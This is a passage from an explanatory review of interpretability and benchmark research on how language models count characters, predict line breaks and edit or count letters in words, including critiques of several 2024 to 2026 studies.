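To detect the end of a line, a head needs a high score at the newline when the current count i is slightly below the width k. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the line width, one for each value, and compared their directions with those of the 150 probes for the count. In the residual stream, each count probe was most similar to the width probe for the same number, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. They then applied the query and key matrices of one head, which they call a boundary head.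 The similarity of the best-matching pairs rose to almost 1, and in these pairs the count was now slightly below the width. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

The head's matrices twist the character count manifold until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The simplified circle from the previous section shows how one matrix can do this for every count. Suppose the 150 counts lie 2.4 degrees apart, and width k has the same vector as count k. Rotating each cosine-sine pair by the right angle moves every count forward by, for example, five places. A count of 42 then lands on 47 and has a similarity of 0.98 with a width of 50, while a count of 20 lands on 25 and has a similarity of only 0.2 with that width. Because the rotation is the same everywhere, a count of 92 matches a width of 100 exactly as well as 42 matches 50.

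This wouldn't work if Haiku stored the count along a single direction. A matrix could only stretch or shift the values, so the score would keep rising as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end. This is a second reason for a curved representation, besides the need to tell neighbouring counts apart.

Rippled curves made of sine and cosine waves can slide along themselves in this way, but the curves from the researchers' simulation of points on a sphere generally can't. The simulation therefore explains why Haiku's curve has ripples, but not why the boundary heads can twist it.

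The ripples also raise the scores of some wrong pairs, but the softmax largely removes this problem by turning moderate differences in score into large differences in attention. The same mechanism can handle text whose lines are separated by something other than a newline, such as a double newline or a vertical bar.

### Why one head is not enough

For a given line width, the vector at the newline is fixed. A boundary head can only copy more or less of it, depending on its attention, so its output moves back and forth along a nearly straight line. Two distances on either side of its peak can therefore produce similar outputs, as 5 and 17 characters remaining do for one of Haiku's boundary heads.

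Haiku avoids this problem by using several boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 39, and measured where each head's output changes most.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

The three outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions, which account for 92% of the variation. Distances from the line's end are evenly spaced along this curve. The researchers compare the arrangement to stereoscopic vision, although the heads usually come in sets of about three rather than two. These sets occur in more than one layer. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others.

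The combined output activates latents that respond to a particular number of characters remaining. These latents appear about a third of the way through the model, and their activity doesn't depend on the next word. The researchers compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

They tested this representation in the same two ways as the character count. Erasing the two-dimensional subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they swapped in the average vector for a different number of characters remaining, which changed how likely Haiku was to predict a newline. The completion " aluminum." needs ten characters, so it should fit when the swapped-in value is ten or more.

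### Does the next word fit?

Haiku also needs an estimate of the next word. In the aluminum prompt, the latent with the most influence on the output is a "break predictor" late in the model. Its two strongest inputs are a latent that promotes the word "aluminum" and a latent for the approaching end of the line. The break predictor raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other latents suppress the newline when the next token only just fits.

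To find the geometry behind this step, the researchers averaged Haiku's vectors about 90% of the way through the model. They calculated one average for each number of characters remaining and one for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature.

Ignoring the curvature, let r be the number of characters remaining and n the length of the next word including its space. If u and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, the vector is

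x = r u + n w

and the line should end whenever

(w − u) · x = n − r > 0

The points where n = r form a flat boundary between "break" and "don't break". With a width of 50 and a count of 42, r is 8.

| Next word | n | n − r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣tin | 4 | −4 | write the word |
| ␣aluminum | 9 | 1 | break the line |

If u and w were the same direction, x would record only the sum r + n. Eight characters remaining with a nine-character word would then give the same vector as nine remaining with an eight-character word, though Haiku should break the line only in the first case. Any two different directions would allow the comparison, but perpendicular ones also keep noise in one estimate from affecting the other.

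When the researchers added the average vectors in pairs, a plane separated the cases in which the next token fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this plane had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position where the line should end scores higher than a random position where it shouldn't 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An AUC of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of decisions are correct. Most tokens aren't followed by a newline, so a rule with this AUC could still produce many false alarms. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word rather than from the comparison. The researchers also used the length of the token that came next in the text, which may not be the one Haiku predicted.

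Haiku doesn't seem to use the more general method of working out the probability of every possible next word and giving the newline the total probability of those that are too long. Suppose that, without line breaks, it gave "aluminum" 60% and "tin" 40%. With eight characters left, this method would give the newline 60% and leave "tin" at 40%. The researchers tested for this by removing the newlines from a prompt and comparing Haiku's predictions at the same point, and the two sets of probabilities were quite different.

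The space left on a line helps predict the next word even after the line has ended. If Haiku breaks the line with eight characters left, the next word must have at least eight letters, because a seven-letter word and the space before it would have fitted. The researchers found latents on newlines that record how much room was left, which should help Haiku predict "aluminum" and rule out "tin" at the start of the next line.

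### Fooling the count

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to design inputs that should make Haiku misjudge a line, which they compare to optical illusions. They found that in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, this string marks a place where a line count might reasonably restart.

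They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no meaning, without changing the line lengths. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier newline, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction.

To find out how unusual "@@" is, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same two places. Half were a repeated character, but this made no clear difference. Most sequences moderately raised or lowered the newline's probability from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The researchers list seven sequences, about 4% of those they tried, that substantially disrupted the prediction: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Nearly all are common in code or serve as separators.

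The more a sequence drew the heads' attention away from the newline, the more it tended to change the prediction. This supports the proposed mechanism, but code-like characters could also affect the prediction in other ways, such as by making the text look less like prose wrapped at a fixed width. A stricter test would keep the inserted characters and force the heads to attend to the newline as before. If the newline prediction returned, the change in attention would be the cause.

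The type of text doesn't explain a second version of the illusion as easily. The researchers asked Haiku which of two texts was shorter. Haiku picked a text containing "@@" as the shorter one, even when it was longer, unless the part after the "@@" was longer than the whole of the other text. These answers are consistent with Haiku counting from the marker instead of from the beginning of the text. The order of the options made no difference.

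### Lists of latents or curves

The same mechanism can be described as a list of latents and how strongly each affects the others, or as a few curves and the operations that heads perform on them. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true but say that the list carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple operation into many small pieces.

By a rough calculation, a description of the boundary heads in terms of latents can be much longer than a geometric one. Ten latents represent the character count. If ten more represented the line width, a full description of one boundary head would need 100 numbers, one for each pairing of a count latent with a width latent, and three heads would need 300. The geometric description needs a curve for the count, a curve for the width and one offset per head.

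The researchers still needed the latents to find the curves and to learn that the line width is represented at the newlines. For example, one boundary head's strongest match was between a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. The latents were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths.

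Geometry is also harder to apply to other problems. Counts and widths are numbers that a program can calculate for every token, so the researchers could average the vectors for each value and plot them. Most of what a model represents has no such scale. For the steps that involve meaning, such as predicting that element 13 is aluminum, they relied on latents alone.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and argue that interpretability research should treat shapes, rather than single directions, as its basic units. They distinguish two good ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. It can use a small group of latents that are all active together and whose directions span the space containing the curve, or it can "tile" the curve, with each latent covering one stretch, as Haiku's count latents do.

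In practice, the autoencoders they studied mostly did something in between, which they call dilution. Many redundant latents were active at each point, some specific to one stretch of the curve and others not. In a test on artificial data with known curves, allowing too few latents to be active at once broke the curve into unrelated pieces, and allowing too many produced dilution.

They think this explains several complaints about sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can tile the same curve differently and so appear to disagree. Pushing a vector along one latent's direction moves it off the curve instead of along it. And a description of one latent makes little sense without its neighbours.

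Haiku's count of characters in a line is a favourable case by this standard, since crosscoders of different sizes divided it up in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a line has a fixed starting point. A cycle such as the days of the week doesn't, so there may be no natural place for the first latent to begin.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose a way to find curves without knowing in advance what they represent, by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They admit that latents with mixed roles make this method unreliable, but consider it the best available for now. The SASA autoencoder is one attempt to build the grouping into training, by learning groups of directions.

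A single curve for the character count is itself a simplification. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) treats the same kind of vectors in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B as a surface, because they vary with the line width as well as the count. One edge of that surface is where the count equals the width, and the paper's edge-detection method correctly gave that edge high scores.

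### Does a cleaner curve mean better line breaks?

If the model uses the curve to decide where to break lines, making the curve more regular should improve its line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with lines of up to 300 characters. They measured error as the number of characters between the model's first predicted newline and the correct position, allowing for the length of the next word. Removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5 sharply increased this error, while removing three random directions did not.

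They then trained small sets of extra weights in two ways, on widths up to 150. One version learned to predict the newlines. The other learned only to bring its layer-5 vectors closer to a perfect helix, with no feedback on its predictions. The fit in the table is the share of variation in those vectors that the perfect helix accounts for.

| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix |
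|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the shape of the curve | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error, which is strong evidence that the helix is connected to the behaviour, but most of the improvement came from other changes that the training made. The model with the best line breaks had a barely improved helix, and when Todd and colleagues copied the helix part of either trained model's vectors into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying a different small subspace, or vectors from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement.

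The original model did worst when it had only one to three earlier lines to go by, with an average error of 32.9 characters. Training on newlines cut this to 6.8. This suggests that the model's main weakness was working out the line width, or recognising that the text was wrapped at all, rather than counting. Todd and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### One model, one task

The boundary heads were found in Haiku, a closed model, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has similar heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama for sentences that had a set number of words and ended in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length. Each is most active over a different part of the sentence, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

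The researchers also gave the model prompts with several random strings of equal length. The model had to infer that length, as Haiku infers a line's width, and it stored the length at the mark that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the vectors at two of these marks with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This is direct evidence that the stored length controls the prediction, in a setting close to line wrapping.

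The queries and keys of these heads lie on matching curves with the same ripples as in Haiku. Two of the three heads match best when the position equals the target length, while Haiku's boundary heads match best just before the line width. The heads also respond near the end of tweets, table cells and DNA sequences in ordinary text. Dunefsky and colleagues did not study wrapped prose in this model, and two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku research, so their results aren't an independent confirmation.

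For Haiku itself, the AUC of 0.91 is the closest thing to an overall measure of how well the geometric account predicts line breaks, but it covers only the last step. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the plane doesn't fully explain even that step, because many words consist of several tokens and the plane uses the length of only the next one. They also didn't study how Haiku handles documents whose line width changes, several likely next words of different lengths, or text such as a link whose visible length differs from its length in characters.

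## Which letter tasks fail, and when writing the letters out first helps

A model needs only the lengths of its tokens to break a line correctly. Many other tasks, such as counting the r's in a word or replacing one letter with another, require the letters themselves, and models that spell almost perfectly still fail at many of them.

### Editing letters and editing words

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) is a benchmark built from the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, most of which tokenizers store as single tokens. Each prompt gives four worked examples and then a question. Most tasks come in two versions, one about the letters of a word and one about the words of a sentence. For example, a model must delete every "e" from "there" or every "the" from "the sky is blue". If a model can delete words but not letters, it evidently follows the instruction but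 has trouble with the letters.

The tested models, which had 7 to 132 billion parameters, spelled words well but were much worse at editing them. Command-R+, with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Most of the models also did no better than chance when asked which of two words was closer in spelling to a given word.

*EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) extended the benchmark to eight languages. The table gives the English scores of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as percentages.

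| Task | Example with letters | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | there → t h e r e | 99.5 | – |
| Joining letters | t h e r e → there | 99.6 | – |
| Presence | Is there a "c" in "there"? | 75.7 | 99.9 |
| Deletion | delete every "e": thr | 67.5 | 96.5 |
| Substitution | replace "e" with "a": thara | 51.4 | 98.5 |
| Insertion | add "b" after every "e": thebreb | 13.5 | 96.6 |
| Swapping | swap "t" and "r": rhete | 12.7 | 90.9 |

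Guessing gives 50% on the presence task, so 75.7% is only about halfway from chance to a perfect score. Yet Llama 3.3 spelled 99.5% of words correctly, and a correct spelling is enough to answer the presence question.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do better on some of these tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on English words for three Qwen models, with four worked examples in the prompt. In the last column, Qwen3.6-27B reasons in writing before it answers.

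| Task | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter in the word? | 77.5 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| How long is the word? | 75.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Which word is longest? | 48.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.0 |
| Is the word a palindrome? | 72.0 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Edit distance | 23.0 | 36.5 | 32.0 | 31.5 |

The presence task is nearly solved at 27 billion parameters, but edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one word into another, is still hard for every model except GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It got 89% of edit distances right over words and random strings together, while no other model got above 43%.

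Reasoning before answering gave Qwen3.6-27B a perfect score on word length but made it worse at palindromes. Over words and random strings together, it recognised 91% of the true palindromes without reasoning and 77% with it. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, reasoning raised its overall accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. The worked examples contain only short answers, so they may have led the model to reason less carefully, but Larni and colleagues didn't test this.

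Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes, but this is little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the model may never have reasoned. The paper's table of reasoning costs lists zero reasoning tokens for it.

The benchmark has no letter-counting or letter-editing tasks. It also leaves out closed models and models with over 100 billion parameters, so its scores don't show how the best current systems do. GPT-5's 99% on keystroke logs, described earlier, suggests that large models can at least write out long texts letter by letter.

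### Spelling a word without naming its third letter

Several studies from 2024, including one by Chai and colleagues, found that models often fail to name the letter at a given position in a token. Hiraoka and Inui describe this as a paradox, because models spell whole tokens accurately. A model may write "l a n g u a g e" without error and still get the third letter of "language" wrong when it has to answer immediately.

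Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested the reverse question in *CharBench*, asking seven models from 2023 and 2024 for the position of a given letter in strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted a letter's occurrences correctly 89% of the time but located the first occurrence only 65% of the time and the last 63%. The averages for all seven models were 77%, 44% and 32%. The questions number positions from 0, so some of the errors may come from that convention rather than from trouble with the letters themselves.

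GPT-J shows the same gap on a simpler question, whether a word contains a given letter. Watkins and Bloom gave it two answered examples, whether "human" contains an "e" (N) and whether " rabbit" contains a "b" (Y), then asked a third question, such as whether " peace" contains a "g". GPT-J had to answer with a single token. It answered Y to nearly everything, so it did little better than guessing, and changing the number of examples didn't help. Yet when they prompted GPT-J to spell " peace", or to list its letters in any order, the output contained no "g".

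The probes described earlier could usually read from GPT-J's embeddings whether a letter was present, so the model has the information. Watkins and Bloom tentatively suggest that the number of steps makes the difference. GPT-J runs once for every token it writes, so it gets several runs to spell a word but only one to answer Y or N.

A single run can be enough, however, because GPT-J named the first letter of 96.7% of tokens in one run. A model needs only one fact about a token to name its first letter, but it has to compare "g" with all the letters in " peace" to answer whether the token contains a "g". A tendency to answer Y could also have hidden some of GPT-J's letter knowledge, because the prompt was short and GPT-J isn't trained to answer questions.

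Later models show the same tendency. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 9B spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly but often reported letters that weren't there. For some letters, its wrong yes answers outnumbered its correct ones by about ten to one. That ratio exaggerates the problem for rare letters, because few words contain them, so few yes answers can be correct.

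In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether "hello" contains an "a". It answered "Yes", then went through the letters one at a time, correctly noted that none of them was an "a", and concluded that "a" was the fifth letter. Writing the letters out can help only if the model does it before answering, and here it had already answered.

### "strawberry" both ways

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" when there is no space in front. To give the number of r's immediately, a model must work out in a single forward pass that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and add these counts at the position where it writes the answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were close to chance when they had to answer such questions in one pass.

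The model can also write the letters first, with a running count:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

Each output now needs very little work.

1. To write a letter, the model needs the next letter of one token. The letters already written mark its place in the word.
2. To write a number, it copies the previous number and adds 1 if the letter is an r.
3. To answer, it copies the last number, 3.

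The letters are now separate tokens in the model's input, and every " r" has the same ID, so the model no longer has to work out from the token "berry" that it contains two r's. The partial sums are also in the text, so the model doesn't have to keep them in its internal vectors.

The depth at which letters become available may also matter. In LLaMA3-8B, probes can reliably read the next letter of a spelling only from about 45% of the way through the model. If the same holds when the model counts letters, only the remaining layers can use them. Writing the letters out first would remove that limit, because the model does a new forward pass for each letter.

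The same approach works for finding the third letter of "language". After writing "l 1, a 2, n 3", the model only has to copy the letter next to the 3.

A model that misspells "strawberry" as "s t r a w b e r y" will find two r's even if it counts correctly. Rabe and colleagues report that their ordinary model answered "2" for "strawberry" and the model with spelling bee embeddings answered "3". This is a single prompt, and the wrong answer doesn't show which r the ordinary model missed.

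Writing out the letters also takes many tokens for longer texts. In the hardest task in *SyntaxBench*, a model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and must copy the text between two character positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time, and the others at most 1%. The English documents average 2,128 characters, and numbering each character takes at least two tokens, so an average one would need over 4,000. The models could write up to 8,192 tokens when reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1-32B used an average of 381, far too few to number every character in most of the documents.

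### Splitting an edit into steps

Xiong and colleagues turned the idea into a method for editing words. The model spells the word out, edits the letters, and joins them back into a word. They tested the method on 1,000 frequent English words without further training the models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the best of three ordinary prompts (one worked example, four worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step) and then with the method.

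| Model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.3 → 94.8 | 16.2 → 89.8 | 66.3 → 93.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1 → 91.8 | 46.2 → 81.3 | 78.8 → 91.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 → 72.2 | 12.4 → 63.8 | 33.1 → 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 76.9 | 11.0 → 51.0 | 44.4 → 69.4 |

The gains are largest for insertion, the task on which ordinary prompts did worst. GPT-3.5 scored 5.0% on insertion when told to reason step by step, compared with 16.2% when given four worked examples. The gains seem to come from writing out the letters, not from extra text in general.

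Rebuilding the word is the weakest step. When the stages were tested separately without worked examples, accuracy was 99.3% for spelling out the word, 89.6% for editing the letters and 63.6% for putting them back together. In many of the remaining mistakes, the model returns the normal spelling instead of the edited one. Asked to add a "q" after the "s" in "movies", a model returned "movies", and when it should have changed "chat" to "chac", it left "chat" as it was. In other cases, the model changed only the first of several letters it should have changed, so "data" became "dxta" instead of "dxtx".

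These errors don't come from missing letters. "movies" is simply far more likely text than "moviesq".

### Do tokens hide the letters?

The usual explanation for these failures is that models receive tokens instead of individual letters. The best evidence for this comes from strings that tokenizers split into small pieces. Edman and colleagues repeated the CUTE tasks with random strings of consonants, which average 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for ordinary words. The models did as well as on the words, or better, on every task except joining letters, where they sometimes turned a string such as "c q n r w" into "conquer".

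*Byte Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger difference on CUTE after fine-tuning. The weaker half of its models inserted letters correctly in 17 to 32% of words but in 79 to 95% of random strings. But random strings also lack a familiar form that a model might restore by mistake.

The number of tokens in a word matters surprisingly little. Uzan and Pinter calculated the correlation between correct answers and properties of the word, on a scale from −1 to 1. For letter counting by GPT-4o, it was 0.01 for the number of tokens, −0.10 for the word's length and −0.34 for the true count, so GPT-4o tends to make more mistakes when the letter occurs more often. A 2024 study by Fu and colleagues had also found that accuracy falls with word length, and Uzan and Pinter list it among the studies that found tokenization insignificant.

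The link with the true count may also explain why models look better at counting on *CharBench* than in the tests by Datta and colleagues, who used equal numbers of words in which the letter occurs once, twice and three times. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that usually answers "1" can score well on ordinary words.

Tokens matter more when a model has to locate a letter. GPT-4o's performance on this task correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence), which fits the idea that letters are harder to locate in long tokens. But averaged over all seven models, the position of the first occurrence was a better predictor (−0.31) than the length of its token (−0.23). These correlations are all weak, and long tokens are more common in long words, so the effects of these properties are hard to separate.

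Larni and colleagues found that, without worked examples or reasoning, models gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that are one token, but only 46.2% of those with six or more. They attribute the errors to tokens that hide several letters. If that were the main problem, single-token words should have been hard, because the tokenizer hides all of their letters. A likelier reason is that words with more tokens have more lengths to add up. Gemma 4 counted 11 characters in "undeclared", which it receives as "unde", "cl" and "ared". The correct sum is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, and the mistake could come from a wrong length or from wrong addition.

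Two other versions of English in *EXECUTE* come closest to separating the effect of letters being hidden inside tokens from the effect of familiar words. In one, Edman and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 English as separate bytes, so each letter was its own token but the words were still recognisable. In the other, they replaced each English letter with an Amharic character. Tokenizers also split most of these characters into bytes, and the words no longer look like English.

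| Letter task | Ordinary English | English as bytes | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Deletion | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Substitution | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Insertion | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Swapping | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |

Llama 3.3 can evidently carry out all of these edits, because it did so almost perfectly on words it couldn't recognise. Separating the letters alone improved results only modestly. Edman and colleagues conclude that a model's exposure to English interferes by making it favour real words over the odd strings these tasks require.

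However, unfamiliarity with the byte format could explain part of what looks like a preference for real words. Llama 3.3 had rarely received English as bytes, and its score for inserting whole words fell from 96.6% to 1.4%. Edman and colleagues expect some fine-tuning on English as bytes to raise the scores considerably. If insertion stayed far below 98.6% after that, the preference for real words would be the better explanation.

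## Counting letters in a word: what the model holds and what it answers

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may not represent the correct count, or it may represent it in its internal vectors but output a different number. Datta and colleagues argue that models compute the correct count in their early and middle layers, but that a few components near the output then suppress it.

### One word, one letter, one output

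Datta and colleagues built 10,000 prompts from dictionary words. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's most probable next token counts as its answer, so the model can't spell the word out first. The letter occurs once, twice or three times in equal numbers of prompts, so guessing among the three gives 33% accuracy.

The tests covered Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in their original and instruction-tuned versions. The original versions scored close to 33%, and the instruction-tuned versions around 40%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

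The answers hardly depended on the word. The original Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three counts. Most of the tuned models alternated between "1" and "2".

These habits also affect the results for particular letters. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels and on letters at the start or end of the word. But a letter at both ends occurs at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" gets every such word wrong. Vowels also tend to occur more than once. The lower scores may therefore reflect how often "1" is the wrong answer rather than how hard those letters are to count.

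In trials from November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models gave the right number of r's in "strawberry" when asked directly but still made mistakes on small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

### Reading the count with probes

To test whether the models hold the count, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer to predict how many times that letter occurs, including zero. They trained the probes at three places in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over all letters.

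| Where the probe reads | What it must give | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a single token | the count within that token | over 90% in the early layers |
| the last token of the word | the count in the whole word | over 80% |
| the last token of the prompt | the count in the whole word | below 80% in every layer |

The model writes its answer from the last of these positions, and some information about the count seems to be lost before it gets there. The probe still does far better than the model's own answers. Datta and colleagues call this a failure to use information that is present.

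The averages combine letters with different chance levels. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q probably had only two possible counts, which would make chance accuracy 50%, while the probe for e had more.

Datta and colleagues ran no control with random labels, and argue in an appendix that they didn't need one. The training and test data share no words or tokens, so memorised labels can't help. Their probes are also linear, which limits what the probes can memorise, and a token's ID doesn't reveal its letters.

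Random labels are a good check for single tokens but a weaker one for whole words. The training and test sets share no words, but they can share tokens, so a probe may get a new word right by recognising a familiar ending such as "berry", as with Acharya and colleagues' probes. Random labels would also fail to show whether a probe was using word length. Length alone could hardly produce 80%, but Datta and colleagues didn't match their words by length.

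### Which letter did the prompt ask about?

To answer, the model has to select the right count, a step that the probes leave out. "distribution" contains three i's and two t's, and the vector at the end of the word may hold both counts, along with those of other letters. The researchers trained the probe for i to read out the count of i's, but the model has to work out from the prompt that the question is about i, then bring the 3 to the position where it answers.

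Applying the i probe to prompts that ask about the t's would test for this step. If the probe still gives 3, the vector holds the count of i's whatever the question is, and the model hasn't yet selected an answer. Acharya and colleagues made a similar comparison for other letter questions, but Datta and colleagues report none for counting.

A model could therefore hold every letter's count and still never compute the answer to the question. This would also be a failure to use information, but it wouldn't require any component to suppress anything.

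### Two measures of preference

To follow the answer through the layers, Datta and colleagues use two measures. The first compares logits:

Δ = L(correct count) − average L of the two strongest wrong answers

The wrong answers are in practice the other two counts. The second measure compares probabilities:

Δ_p = P(the model's answer) − P(correct count)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "1" a logit of 3 and "2" and "3" a logit of 2 each, and that the correct count is 3. Then Δ is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. If no other tokens matter, the probabilities are 0.58 for "1" and 0.21 for each of the others, so Δ_p is about 0.36.

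Ignoring normalisation, Δ is a linear function of the residual stream, which makes it convenient for measuring how much each component contributes. The researchers use Δ for activation patching, and Δ_p with the logit lens to measure how far the model moves away from the correct count at each depth.

### Is the correct count suppressed?

Datta and colleagues calculated Δ_p through the layers of two models on about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. The gap widened most in the last two layers. The table shows how much each part added, in percentage points of probability.

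| Part of the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 | almost none |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The paper concludes that these parts form a "negative circuit" that overrides the correct count. It also puts the effect of Qwen's whole last layer at about 30 points, although the effects of the layer's two parts add up to only 17, and it doesn't explain the difference. The effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

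Part of this result follows from the choice of prompts. The model's answer is by definition its most probable token, so on a wrongly answered prompt Δ_p must be above zero at the final layer. In the early layers, the logit lens normally gives digits almost no probability, so Δ_p starts near zero. It must therefore rise at some layer, and the experiment shows only that it rises late.

The gap can also widen while the correct count becomes more likely. Suppose a layer raises the probability of "1" from 0.10 to 0.45 and that of the correct "3" from 0.08 to 0.15. Δ_p then grows from 0.02 to 0.30. If the model had first favoured the correct count and then switched to a wrong one, Δ_p would be negative in some middle layer, but Datta and colleagues describe no such stage.

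Qwen's numbers also fit a simpler explanation. The model answers "1" to nearly everything, so its last layers probably raise the score of "1" whether or not it is correct. Words where the letter occurs once would show this, but Qwen gets those right, and the experiment excludes correctly answered prompts. In the table, a general tendency to answer "1" would therefore look the same as a circuit that works against the correct count.

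### Searching for the heads that carry the count

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching to look for attention heads that bring the count to the end of the prompt. They changed the word, the letter or both. For example, they replaced "apple" with "ada" in a question about a's, which changes the correct count from 1 to 2. They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

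restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)

A value of 1 means that the patch restored the preference completely, and a negative value means that it made matters worse.

Information moved from the word and the letter to later positions in the middle and late layers, but no layer's attention had a strong effect. Restoration was under 5% and spread over many layers, and no head's attention pattern suggested that it carried letters. With acronyms in GPT-2, by contrast, restoring one head was enough to make the correct letter the most likely prediction.

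One head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the preference for the correct count by 10 to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as support for late suppression. They say the head is in the final layer but label it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

The patching results and the suppression curves also come from different prompts. For patching, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt. In a model that nearly always answers "1", those original prompts mostly ask about words in which the letter occurs once. The suppression curves come from prompts the model got wrong.

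A more direct test would be to remove the late components and check whether the model then gives the correct count. Datta and colleagues didn't do this for letters, but a study of another counting task did.

### Is the count in a direction the output ignores?

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't need suppression. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each digit. If the count lies along a direction at right angles to those rows, it can't affect the answer. Garcia measured this mainly with questions about how many animals a passage mentions. In Qwen3-8B, the direction a probe used to read the count was no closer to the digit rows than a random direction.

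Garcia also tested letter counting on Qwen3-8B. When the model could choose only among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 49.3% of the time. A probe was right 96.8% of the time, and retraining only the nine digit rows of W_U raised the model's accuracy to 98.0%. When the model could choose any token, it reached 57.7% with rows retrained for that purpose.

Retraining nine rows on the model's final vectors amounts to training another linear probe, with nine outputs. The 98.0% therefore confirms that the count is still readable at the end of the model, but it doesn't show that badly aligned rows caused the original errors. It is evidence against the idea that late layers erase the count, at least in this model. Those layers may still override the count by raising another answer's score more.

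This is a single-author preprint, and its figures depend heavily on the setting. Without any intervention, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at counting animals ranges from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and how many tokens the model is allowed to write.

### Counting a repeated word

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried removing a late component. The model is given a list, such as "apple" written ten times with spaces in between, and must say how often the word appears. Each "apple" is one token, so the model doesn't need to know how the word is spelled.

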